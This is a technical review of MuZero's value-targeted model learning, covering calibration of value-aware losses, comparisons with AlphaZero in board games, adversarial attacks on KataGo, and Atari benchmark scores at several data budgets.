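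For exploration, the most important restriction is that the bound covers only the policy MuZero plays, while the planning guarantee requires correct values for all deterministic policies. In the boat game with ten rows, the boat can reach 55 cells and has two buttons in each, which makes $2^{55}$ deterministic policies, or about 36 quadrillion. Grimm and colleagues explain that, in general, none of them can be left out, because the omitted policy may be the only optimal one and the model could then give it the wrong value. If the boat always turns left, the bound doesn't cover the policy that leads to the treasure, so MuZero could drive its loss to zero and still have a model that doesn't reliably predict the treasure's value.

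Training the model on more policies is a partial remedy. Grimm and colleagues stored copies of MuZero's past policies and value functions and trained the model to predict those values too, correcting for the difference between the old policies and the one that produced the data. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median human-normalised score across all 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game and no store of old experience. The change doesn't address the missing policy in the boat game, because it adds only policies that the agent has already found.

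### One family of losses

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, put MuZero's value loss and IterVAML into a single formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big( \hat V\big(\hat x^{(m)}\big) - \big[\, r^{(m)} + \dots + \gamma^{b-1} r^{(m+b-1)} + \gamma^b\, V_{\text{tar}}\big(x^{(m+b)}\big) \big] \Big)^2\Big]$$

The model runs for $m$ steps to reach the imagined state $\hat x^{(m)}$, where the value function $\hat V$ predicts the value. The target is the sum of the next $b$ real rewards after the real state at step $m$, plus an estimate of the remaining return from a stored value function $V_{\text{tar}}$. The sampled form of IterVAML has $b=0$, so its target is the stored value function's estimate for the real state, while MuZero has $b \ge 1$. When $m=0$, the formula doesn't use the model and is an ordinary model-free loss.

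MuZero's Atari loss combines the cases from $m=0$ to $m=5$, all with $b=10$. Voelcker and colleagues mention UCRL-VTR only as related work, but its regression corresponds to $m=1$ and $b=0$, except that it averages the value over all the next states possible under a model before squaring the error. The formula above draws one imagined state, squares the error and then averages.

### The coin flip

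The order makes no difference for a deterministic model, which predicts only one next state. For a model that assigns probabilities to several next states, the order adds a penalty for randomness. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The true model also draws 0 or 10, independently of what happened in the game. The two draws differ half the time, giving a squared error of 100, and otherwise agree, so the true model's average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 is off by 5 every time, so its average squared error is 25.

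In general, the sampled loss is the squared error in the average value, plus the variance of the real outcome, plus the variance of the model's predictions. Only the last term is a problem, because the model can reduce it by becoming less random than the environment.

The model that always predicts 5 has the right average, so planning one step ahead with it would do no harm. The trouble starts when no state is worth exactly 5. Suppose the only other available state is worth 4:

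| Model's prediction | Average value | Sampled loss | Loss with the average inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, equally likely (true) | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 with probability 5/6, 10 with probability 1/6 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 26 | 26 |

The sampled loss is lowest for the model that always predicts 4, although that model's average is wrong and the other two models' averages are right. More data would not help, because these are already the expected losses. Voelcker and colleagues call a loss uncalibrated if a wrong answer can have a lower loss than an available right one, and they prove that sampled losses of this family are uncalibrated for models that make random predictions. UCRL-VTR's regression doesn't have this problem, as its expected errors in the last column show.

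MuZero's loss has a further problem with such models because it also trains the value function. Suppose a perfect model generates the state worth 0. Half the time, the real game has gone to the state worth 10, and the loss then pulls the value of the generated state towards 10. Over many samples, both states get an average target of 5, so the loss on the generated step trains the value function to value them equally.

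### Deterministic models

MuZero's model is deterministic, and Voelcker and colleagues find that the loss is calibrated for deterministic models even when the environment is random. In the coin-flip example, the dynamics function can output a hidden state that the prediction function values at 5, and this state need not correspond to either real outcome. Oh and colleagues had conjectured that such a model could be enough, and their value model performed well when the goals in their maze moved at random.

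Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable deterministic model exists if the states form one connected, bounded space and the transition probabilities, the encoding and the value function are all continuous. The value function then takes every value between its minimum and its maximum, so some state has exactly the average value. Board positions in Go, chess and shogi are separate points and don't meet these conditions, but the proof isn't needed there because moves in these games have no random outcomes. The proof doesn't show that training will find the model.

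It also covers only one step. A search that looks further ahead has to allow for the agent seeing the outcome and adapting to it. If the best action after heads differs from the best action after tails, the search can't determine which one to plan for from a single hidden state that represents both outcomes.

Stochastic MuZero, a 2022 extension by Antonoglou and colleagues, gives the model random transitions so that it can plan in stochastic environments. According to Voelcker and colleagues, this extension changed the model's architecture but did not adapt the value loss. Whether it has the coin-flip problem depends on how the model is trained, because the proof assumes that the model draws its outcome independently of the real one. A model that received the real outcome during training would not meet that assumption.

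The calibration result therefore does not count against the 2019 MuZero, which used a deterministic model on deterministic games. It matters more for the claim that MuZero's results support value-targeted learning in general, because UCRL-VTR's theorem covers stochastic environments and probabilistic models, where the two losses behave differently.

### A correction and its tests

An agent can draw any number of samples from its own model, so it can estimate the variance of the predictions and subtract it from the loss. Voelcker and colleagues call the result calibrated VAML. In the coin-flip example, the correction lowers the true model's loss from 50 to 25 and leaves "always 4" at 26, so the true model now has the lower loss. With $k$ samples, the correct amount to subtract is the variance divided by $k$, as in the paper's proof. The formula in the main text gives this amount on average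 for two samples, but three times this amount for four, the number used in the larger experiments.

The correction makes the model's average value right but doesn't give each state its own correct value. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary loss on real states. MuZero's loss already includes such a term for the encoded position.

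The first experiments used random environments with 50 states, each with ten possible successors. The policy was fixed, the agent knew the rewards, and the only task was to estimate values. The experiments varied the randomness of the environment and the capacity of the model, with 1,000 environments for each setting. The corrected IterVAML loss gave the lowest value errors except in almost deterministic environments, where the correction made no difference. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models' predictions were highly random at the start of training.

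The second set of tests used neural networks on seven simulated control tasks, three with a humanoid body and four with a dog. The researchers built their agent on TD-MPC, which uses a MuZero-style loss for continuous actions, and compared deterministic and stochastic models that predicted one step ahead. With stochastic models, the correction clearly improved results for the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks, but had less effect on the dog tasks. It also made less difference for the IterVAML-style loss, where it affects only the model.

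Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. On the humanoid tasks, the best agent combined a deterministic model with the uncorrected IterVAML-style loss. That loss generally did better than the MuZero-style one. This is evidence for the simpler target that value-targeted regression uses, though it comes from a different kind of task and a much smaller agent than DeepMind's.

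All of these agents also had a loss that the original MuZero lacked, which trained the model to predict the encoding of the next state. Without it, agents with either kind of value loss failed completely on the humanoid tasks. Agents that kept it but had no value loss for the model also failed there. Voelcker and colleagues explain that predicting the next encoding lets the model learn useful transitions before the value estimates are any good, which helps when rewards are rare.

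## Results in Go, chess and shogi

MuZero has no proven regret bound, so the evidence for its method is how well it plays. Board games are the cleanest test because AlphaZero runs nearly the same search with the true rules instead of a learned model. If MuZero's model lost information that matters for planning, MuZero should play worse than AlphaZero.

### Strength at 800 simulations

Schrittwieser and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, the rating scale of competitive chess. For each game, they held a tournament between a baseline player and versions of MuZero from different stages of training. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move, which took about as long as the 100 milliseconds the baseline had. An appendix lists the baselines as Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaZero, presumably for chess, shogi and Go respectively, but according to the caption to the main results, the ratings come from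 games against AlphaZero. The main results compare MuZero with AlphaZero's rating in all three games.

Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If players $a$ and $b$ have the ratings $e_a$ and $e_b$, the probability that $a$ wins is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_b - e_a)/400}}$$

A player who is 100 points ahead should win about 64 games in 100, and one who is 400 points ahead about 91.

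By the end of training, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. The MuZero paper plots the ratings as curves and doesn't give a figure for the difference in Go. A difference of 20 Elo points, for example, would mean that MuZero wins about 53 games in 100.

Even a slight edge is a little surprising, since MuZero spent less computation on each position. AlphaZero's network processes every new position in the search from scratch, using 20 residual blocks, groups of layers that each add a correction to their input. MuZero's dynamics function has 16. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may be storing computation in the search tree. Its dynamics function starts from the previous hidden state, which already holds the results of earlier processing. A hidden state five moves below the root has therefore been through 96 blocks, 16 for the root and 16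 for each move. This explanation is plausible, but the training runs also differed in other ways. Counting unrolled steps, MuZero trained on about 12 billion positions, compared with some 2.9 billion in AlphaZero's published run.

### Longer searches in Go

MuZero could match AlphaZero at 800 simulations even with a poor model, because a good policy network can play well with very little search. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore tested much longer searches in Go. They took the fully trained networks of both programs, which had learned from searches of about 0.1 seconds, and gave them up to 10 seconds per move. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at 10 seconds, which is about 80,000 simulations at the same speed.

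A learned model's errors matter more in long searches for two reasons. Long searches go deeper than the five steps MuZero unrolls in training, so small errors have more chances to build up. They also compare more moves, and a search that picks the best-looking move tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose 100 moves are all worth 0 and the model's estimates are typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate will then be about 0.25. If the learned dynamics produced many such errors, extra search time would help MuZero less than AlphaZero, which can also misjudge values but always simulates positions correctly.

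This result is the paper's strongest evidence that a value-trained model can support deep search. In board games, the model learns only from game results and search policies, and these targets were enough for it to retain the information that decides a game of Go as it predicts ahead. The test doesn't separate the effects of the two targets, and the paper doesn't report the same test for chess or shogi. It also measures planning after training, so it can't show whether the agent explored well during training.

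Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined why search works despite an imperfect model. They trained small MuZero networks on 9-by-9 Go and on Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The further ahead the model predicted, the less accurate its values and the board images decoded from its hidden states became. Larger searches still kept improving play in both games.

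Guei and colleagues' explanation is that the search averages many values before it compares moves. In Go, the average over 15 or 30 successive imagined positions was much more accurate than a single value from deep in the tree, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. They also argue mathematically that the search still finds the best move in the long run if the average error goes to zero, but they base this condition on their experiments and don't prove it. The condition would fail if the model made the same mistake about every position in a branch, since averaging can't remove an error that all the values share.

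MuZero's search can run past the end of a game because no rule stops it there. In one Gomoku tree, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, and the model still predicts a win for Black. Values stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end, so MuZero probably loses little by not having a stopping rule. The networks tested were also trained to reconstruct the board, so they are weaker evidence about models trained on values and policies alone.

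### Conditions of the comparison

MuZero still receives a list of legal moves at the root, but this probably matters little in long searches, where nearly all the simulated moves lie deeper in the tree. The format of the inputs may help more. In Go, the hidden state is a 19-by-19 grid like the board, and the input for a move marks the point where the stone goes. In chess, eight grids encode each move, including the square the piece leaves, its destination and any promotion. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that the game is played on a board or what a move consists of.

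MuZero's opponents are now old. Stockfish 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top engine in 2016, so a program that matched the best engines of 2019 could be far behind today's. This weakens any claim that MuZero is among the strongest players, but it doesn't affect the comparison with AlphaZero, which is the one that tests the learned model.

A tournament among versions of one program can also misrepresent their strength. The developers of the Go program KataGo warn that their ratings may be slightly inflated because their networks play only one another. They include a variety of networks in the rating games to avoid "rock-paper-scissors" cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo cannot represent such a cycle because it gives each player a single number.

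DeepMind used more than a thousand TPUs for each board game, so the results don't show how MuZero and AlphaZero would compare with an ordinary amount of compute.

### A smaller, independent comparison

In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaZero and MuZero on 9-by-9 Go and 8-by-8 Othello, using one machine with four graphics cards. Each program used a network with three residual blocks and trained on 600,000 games of self-play. During training, the standard versions of both algorithms ran 200 simulations per move, and Gumbel versions ran 2 or 16. In the evaluation, every program ran 400.

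| Simulations in training | 9-by-9 Go | 8-by-8 Othello |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (standard search) | about equal | AlphaZero clearly stronger |
| 16 (Gumbel search) | MuZero stronger | AlphaZero generally stronger |
| 2 (Gumbel search) | AlphaZero stronger | AlphaZero generally stronger |

The paper concludes that MuZero "excels" in 9-by-9 Go, but its results don't support so strong a claim. The two programs are described as similar at 200 simulations in the results section. Each rating comes from 200 games against a fixed opponent, so its margin of error is about 50 points or more in each direction, and differences of a few dozen points would be hard to detect. Each setting also had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the outcome depends on luck.

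The Othello result is more useful because the learned model seems to be a disadvantage there. Wu and colleagues suggest that Othello is harder to model because a single move can flip discs all over the board, while a move in Go usually just adds a stone. A value-trained model doesn't have to reproduce every disc, but the discs determine who wins in Othello, so it can't leave out many of them. This explanation is untested, and more training or larger networks might close the gap.

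In Go with two simulations, Gumbel MuZero was the weakest of the six programs. Wu and colleagues think that two simulations may be too few for learning both the representation and the dynamics, neither of which AlphaZero needs to learn because it has the rules. On this evidence, MuZero can match a program with a perfect simulator in some board games, but should not be expected to do so in all of them.

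### The strongest programs of 2026

Today's leading chess and Go programs mostly still use the known rules to simulate moves. A chess simulator is exact and needs very little computation, so replacing it with a neural network would require more computation and could introduce errors, for no obvious gain.

Stockfish 19, released in 2026, regularly finishes first in engine championships. It applies the rules of chess directly and uses a small, fast neural network to evaluate positions. Its developers trained this network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a network from another program, Leela Chess Zero. They report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over the previous version.

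Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design more closely. Its early networks were convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring squares, and they had trouble with pieces that act across the whole board. A transformer lets distant squares exchange information directly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the best transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than the best convolutional network when both played without search. KataGo also learns through self-play, from more than 95 million training games so far, and has searched a graph instead of a tree since 2022.

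Value learning is thus central to all three programs, and Stockfish even learns its evaluations from another program's values. But all three use the learned values to evaluate positions they generate with the true rules, so the popularity of neural evaluation in game programs isn't additional evidence for value-targeted model learning. It isn't evidence against MuZero's model either, because DeepMind wanted a method for problems without a simulator and used board games to compare it with a perfect simulator.

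### Why self-play may make up for missing optimism

Ayoub and colleagues wrote that smart exploration may be optional in some environments. Two-player board games are likely examples, because self-play provides much of the experience that an optimistic agent has to seek out.

Even random games produce wins and losses, so MuZero's value targets are informative from the start, unlike those of the boat player who expects nothing from the chest. Self-play keeps game results informative as the program improves, because its opponent is always about as strong as it is. The outcome of a game between evenly matched players carries one bit of information, compared with about 0.08 bits when one player wins 99% of the time. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose almost every game and learn little about which moves were better. Self-play also means that nobody has to design a series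 of gradually harder opponents.

In self-play, the opponent also does some of the exploring. If MuZero overrates a defence, the other side gains by breaking it, and MuZero searches for a way to do so whenever it plays that side. When an attack succeeds, the loss lowers MuZero's estimate of the defence's value. In the terms of UCRL-VTR's proof, self-play is good at producing disappointment, the part of the regret an agent can learn from.

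Self-play is less effective at correcting missed opportunities. If the network wrongly rates a move as bad, it does so for both players. Neither will play the move except through the noise and random move choice used in training, and even then the search may reject it. A class of positions can therefore stay rare, even though a player who knew about them could use them to win. An optimistic agent would keep trying the move for as long as it remained uncertain about the consequences.

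This account fits the results, but DeepMind didn't test it. The MuZero paper reports no board-game run without the noise and none with an added bonus for uncertainty. The ratings also don't show how many good moves MuZero has never tried, because its tournament opponents were mostly earlier versions of itself that played similarly.

### Positions that KataGo misjudged

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of from self-play. Its search queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions, and then against KataGo with longer searches.

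The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. A second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group, which usually decided the game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

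This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs can nevertheless beat the adversary. Its win rate against KataGo would put it some 600 Elo points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it far below, so no single rating can describe its strength. MuZero's high Elo rating is likewise weak evidence of how well it would play against an opponent unlike those in its tournament.

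More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. Averaging over many positions doesn't prevent these losses, presumably because KataGo's network misjudges the ring in nearly all of them.

A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Several other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

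This may be a failure of exploration. KataGo trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does, and Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found the easy exploits. The ring attack is hard to carry out against an opponent who understands it, so two copies of KataGo would seldom have gained by trying it. If both copies evaluated the ring as safe, neither would have attacked it.

KataGo's developers then began a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. The new networks learned to beat the original adversary, which is what one would expect if the games had simply lacked examples. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained the adversary further and got past this defence and two others:

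- Against KataGo's network from May 2024, which had trained on ring positions, a new ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 simulations per move.
- The researchers alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations, with about a quarter of the computation that had gone into the defender.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the local processing of convolutions was to blame. The new program lost 78% of games to a ring attack at the same search length.

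The third result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing a single opponent with identical reasoning "may discourage exploration". They suggest training against a more varied set of opponents.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the first two results. The defenders had trained on many ring positions by then, but they still failed when the attacker changed the size or position of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle. The networks apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. Better exploration would have given KataGo examples sooner, but it might not have cured the weakness.

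UCRL-VTR's theorem does not guarantee protection against such an attack either. It applies to an agent that keeps learning in an environment with fixed transition probabilities. A new opponent changes those probabilities by responding differently to the agent's moves, and the researchers kept KataGo's network fixed while they trained each attacker. An optimistic agent would also have lost its first games against the adversary. The theorem limits how much such an agent loses before it adapts, provided the environment then stays the same.

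KataGo is given the rules of Go and doesn't have to predict the next position, so these losses are not direct evidence about learned transition models. They concern the values and policies learned through self-play, which also supplies MuZero's training targets. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack by another team that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move, the number MuZero used in its own tournaments. MuZero may well have similar weaknesses, and because its dynamics function learns from values and search policies, it might also fail to preserve features of a position that those targets don't reflect.

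## Atari scores against other agents

MuZero's strongest Atari rivals in 2019 used no model, and several later rivals use models that predict the screen. The benchmark has 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. The agent sees the screen, chooses among up to 18 joystick and button combinations, and usually repeats each choice for four frames. Its reward is the change in the game's score.

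Researchers measure an agent's experience in frames, and Atari games run at 60 frames per second. MuZero's 20 billion frames equal more than ten years of nonstop play in each game. A common smaller budget, 200 million frames, is about 39 days of play, and the smallest common one, 400,000 frames, is less than two hours. An agent that does well with one budget may do badly with another, so scores are only comparable within the same budget.

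### The human-normalised score

A thousand points is a poor result in some Atari games and impossible in others. Researchers therefore rescale each score so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In Alien, random play earns 228 points and the human tester 7,128. MuZero scored 741,813, which gives

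$$\frac{741{,}813 - 228}{7{,}128 - 228} \approx 107.5$$

or about 10,750%. The tester was a professional who had practised each game for about two hours, so 100% is well below expert play. DeepMind published these reference scores in 2015, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them.

The percentage depends as much on the tester's score as on the agent's. In Time Pilot, the tester beat random play by only 1,661 points, so MuZero's score of 476,764 converts to 28,487%. Time Pilot, Assault and Krull together account for 29% of MuZero's mean over the 57 games, and the ten games with the highest percentages account for 61%.

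The median avoids this problem but doesn't show how low the worst scores are. MuZero's median of 2,041% is its score in River Raid, with 28 games above and 28 below. MuZero scores below the human tester in six games, and raising all six scores to 2,000% would leave the median unchanged.

The mean is also sensitive to the reference scores. Schrittwieser and colleagues give random play a score of 0 in Video Pinball. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses 16,257, only 1,411 points below the human tester's score. With that reference, MuZero's score in this one game would rise from 5,557% to about 68,400%, and its mean over all 57 games from 4,999% to about 6,100%. Means from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the agents had the same amount of data.

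### MuZero and R2D2 in 2019

The previous record holder was R2D2, a model-free agent that learns from replayed sequences of play. MuZero had a median score of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%, compared with R2D2's 1,921% and 4,025%. MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, and R2D2 used 37.5 billion. Ape-X, another model-free agent, had reached a median of 434% and a mean of 1,696% with 22.8 billion frames.

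MuZero's lead over R2D2 is small in the median score and larger in the mean, but four games (Alien, Frostbite, Assault and James Bond) account for about half of the lead in the mean. Schrittwieser and colleagues count 42 wins for MuZero in 57 games. The rounded scores in their table show 41 wins, two ties and 14 losses, so they presumably counted one of the ties as a win.

Some of these differences mean little. In Seaquest, R2D2 leads MuZero by 20 points out of about a million, and both agents are close to the human record of 999,999, which looks like the limit of the score counter. MuZero did better in most games, but R2D2 was still far ahead in some. It scored 24,236 in Bank Heist, compared with MuZero's 1,279, and more than five times MuZero's score in Q\*bert.

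MuZero also trained for less time than R2D2 (12 hours against five days) and for fewer steps (1 million against 2.16 million). These figures don't show which agent used less computation, because the hardware differed and MuZero had to unroll its model and search before each move.

The comparison with earlier model-based agents is much less informative. MuZero beat SimPLe, the best of them, in all 36 games for which SimPLe had scores. But SimPLe had learned from 400,000 frames, and MuZero from 50,000 times as many, so the result can't show that predicting values works better than predicting future screens, as SimPLe does.

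Because the Atari simulator is deterministic, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of button presses. Schrittwieser and colleagues made this harder by having the agent do nothing for up to 30 frames at the start of each test episode. They also tested MuZero from positions taken from expert human games. Its median score from these positions was 2,282%, calculated with different reference scores. The score in Alien barely fell, while Q\*bert dropped from 72,276 to 39,302 and Boxing from 100 to 57. On the whole, MuZero had learned to play the games, not just repeat a sequence.

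Each game's score is an average over 1,000 test episodes, so chance during testing has little effect on it. Differences between training runs are a bigger concern. DeepMind repeated the training ten times in five games, which is reassuring for those games, but it is unclear how much luck in training affected the scores in the other 52.

### What followed at large budgets

MuZero no longer has the highest mean. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a mean of 11,236% for LBC, a later agent from outside the MuZero family. LBC would still be far ahead of MuZero's 6,100% with the usual Video Pinball reference, which is probably the fairer comparison. DeepMind's Agent57, released in 2020 with added exploration, did better than MuZero in the games where MuZero scored below the human tester.

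The same source compares LBC with human world records, which average about 123,000%. Some 90% of that average comes from Video Pinball, where the record is 89 million points, so the average exaggerates how weak the best agents are. The records in the other 56 games average about 12,300%. In Alien, Hafner and colleagues list a record of 251,916 points, roughly a third of MuZero's score.

### 200 million frames

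MuZero Reanalyze, the version that repeats its searches on old games, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames. The model-free agents in the 2019 comparison were far behind:

- LASER, which shares replayed experience between agents, reached 431%.
- Rainbow, which combines six improvements to Q-learning, reached 231%.
- IMPALA reached 192%.

UNREAL had 250%, but with 250 million frames and settings tuned separately for each game.

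MuZero Reanalyze trained for as many steps as standard MuZero with a hundredth of the frames, so it trained on each move far more often. Its lead over the other agents therefore reflects this reuse of data as well as the model. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, and a model-free agent that replayed its data as often might have closed some of the gap.

DreamerV3 is a more direct challenge to value-trained models, because its model learns to reconstruct the screen. An encoder turns each frame into a set of randomly sampled discrete codes, a sequence model predicts the next codes from the past ones and the action, and a decoder turns the codes back into a picture. The model also predicts rewards and whether the episode continues. Two other networks, one that estimates values and one that chooses actions, learn from imagined sequences of about 15 steps. During play, DreamerV3 samples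 each action from the action network without any search.

Hafner and colleagues report the following scores on the 57 games after 200 million frames:

| Agent | Median | Mean | Mean relative to human records |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (model-free) | 180% | 892% | 21% |
| MuZero | 693% | 3,054% | 66% |
| DreamerV3 | 830% | 3,381% | 74% |

These tests used sticky actions, where the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This prevents agents from relying on memorised sequences of actions, but also makes the game random from the agent's point of view. MuZero's deterministic model may therefore put it at a disadvantage to DreamerV3, which can represent several possible outcomes.

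DreamerV3 leads on these figures, but not by a large margin. Video Pinball alone accounts for about 206 of the 327 percentage points between the two means. The agents also have quite different strengths. MuZero scored 56,835 in Alien, compared with DreamerV3's 10,977, and about twice DreamerV3's score in Ms. Pac-Man. DreamerV3 scored 26,432 in Private Eye, compared with MuZero's 100, and 34 in Freeway, where MuZero scored 0.

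The MuZero version with a median score of 693% may not have been the strongest. DeepMind reported a median of 731% in 2019, without sticky actions. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues, whose Muesli agent matched MuZero without deep search, referred to more recent MuZero results.

DreamerV3 needs much less computation than MuZero. Training it on one game took 7.7 days on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the DreamerV2 paper, estimated that MuZero would need more than two months on one GPU. The GPUs may differ, so the comparison is only approximate. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the DreamerV3 work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) still maintain that DreamerV3 outperforms MuZero with a fraction of the computation.

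"Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models" tests which training signals matter for DreamerV3, using 14 tasks from several benchmarks. One version of the agent stopped errors in predicting rewards and values from shaping the model's internal representation, and another did the same for errors in reconstructing the input. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. An agent can therefore match or beat MuZero on Atari with a model that learns mainly by reconstructing the screen, which weakens any argument that scores as high as MuZero's require value targets. The test doesn't show that reconstruction would improve MuZero, because the two agents differ in almost everything else.

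In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) report a newer result at this budget with Wayfarer, a model-free agent that learns extended skills, such as crossing a room, and can choose a whole skill as a single action. They report the best results so far on ten especially hard games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. This excludes DreamerV3, which played 16 copies of a game at once. Results on ten hard games can't replace an average over all 57, but Wayfarer's largest gains are in games like Private Eye, where MuZero is weak.

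### Two hours of play

The smallest budget allows 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. This is roughly the practice time the human tester had. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, describe the selection as games that don't require advanced exploration or memory. Private Eye is an odd choice by that standard, since most agents score around 100 points there and the human tester scored 69,571.

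MuZero does poorly with so little data, with a median score of 23% and a mean of 56%. EfficientZero, a 2021 modification, raised these to 109% and 195%. One of its changes was an additional training target, called temporal consistency, which compares the predicted hidden state with the encoding of the screen that followed. The model therefore learns from more than rewards, values and policies, though it still doesn't have to reproduce pixels.

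*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept this target but switched to a form of Gumbel search and changed the value target. For fresh data and early in training, the value target is still a bootstrapped return. For older data, it is the average of the value estimates from a new search, which are computed from rewards and states that the model predicts. This avoids the bias from old actions that Schrittwieser and colleagues accepted in Reanalyze, but it depends more on the model's accuracy.

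Wang and colleagues report a median score of 129% and a mean of 243% for EfficientZero V2. The individual game scores in the same table give a median of 123% and a mean of 268%, so the published averages call for some caution. EfficientZero V2 scores higher than its closest rival on both sets of figures.

BBF is a model-free agent. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) gave it a much larger network than usual and updated it eight times for every step in the game. To keep the network from overfitting, they regularly reset part of it to random values. BBF has a median score of 92% and a mean of 225%, and it trains in about six hours on one GPU. Although it is called model-free and does not plan, it still learns something about transitions, because it learns to predict its own internal representation of future states.

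Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean for this benchmark. It averages the middle half of all runs, which reduces the influence of games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull, where agents easily get very high normalised scores. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF and EfficientZero were about equal on this measure, both above 100%, while BBF needed at most a quarter of the running time. They had 50 training runs for BBF but only three for EfficientZero, so the estimate for EfficientZero is much less certain.

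No such figure is available for EfficientZero V2, but its table allows a rough substitute. Averaging the middle 14 of the 26 games gives 130% for EfficientZero V2 and 114% for BBF, and EfficientZero V2 wins 16 games to 10. Its modest lead does not come from one or two extreme scores.

The test conditions also differ. Hafner and colleagues point out that EfficientZero, unlike DreamerV3, resets levels early, which gives it more varied data, and uses information about lost lives and a higher screen resolution. Under EfficientZero's conditions, DreamerV3 would therefore score higher than its median of 49% and mean of 125%, though probably not by enough to close the gap. *MuDreamer* (2024) got results comparable to DreamerV3's at this budget without reconstructing the screen, so reconstruction doesn't seem to be essential for an agent of this type.

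Several agents from 2026 have scores at this budget, but none of them beats EfficientZero V2's mean:

- Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF agents that average their value estimates. The interquartile mean rose from 84% to 96%, at about eight times the computation. They trained both versions only twice per game step to save computation, so the improved agent is still below the original BBF's published result.
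- *NASDAQ* (2026), which adds dynamics prediction to Q-learning, reports a mean of 93%.
- *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% for a single model that plays all the games. The same researchers got 114% from STORM, an earlier world-model agent.

Not all of these projects aimed for the highest score. Training a single model to play every game, for instance, is harder than training a separate network for each.

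### Who leads at each budget

The table brings the main results together. "Runs" means independent training runs per game.

| Agent | Model learns from | Median | Mean | Data and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Billions of frames, 57 games** | | | | |
| R2D2 | no model | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion frames |
| MuZero | rewards, values, policies | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion frames; no sticky actions; 30-minute episodes |
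| **200 million frames, 57 games** | | | | |
| LASER | no model | 431% | – | 2019 comparison |
| MuZero Reanalyze | rewards, values, policies | 731% | 2,169% | no sticky actions; 30-minute episodes |
| MuZero | rewards, values, policies | 693% | 3,054% | sticky actions; different Video Pinball reference |
| DreamerV3 | mainly the screen | 830% | 3,381% | as in the row above; 5 runs |
| **400,000 frames, 26 games** | | | | |
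| MuZero | rewards, values, policies | 23% | 56% | scores from the EfficientZero paper |
| DreamerV3 | mainly the screen | 49% | 125% | 5 runs; no early resets |
| EfficientZero | as MuZero, plus next hidden state | 109% | 195% | 3 runs; early resets |
| BBF | no planning model | 92% | 225% | 50 runs |
| EfficientZero V2 | as MuZero, plus next hidden state | 129% | 243% | game scores give 123% and 268% |

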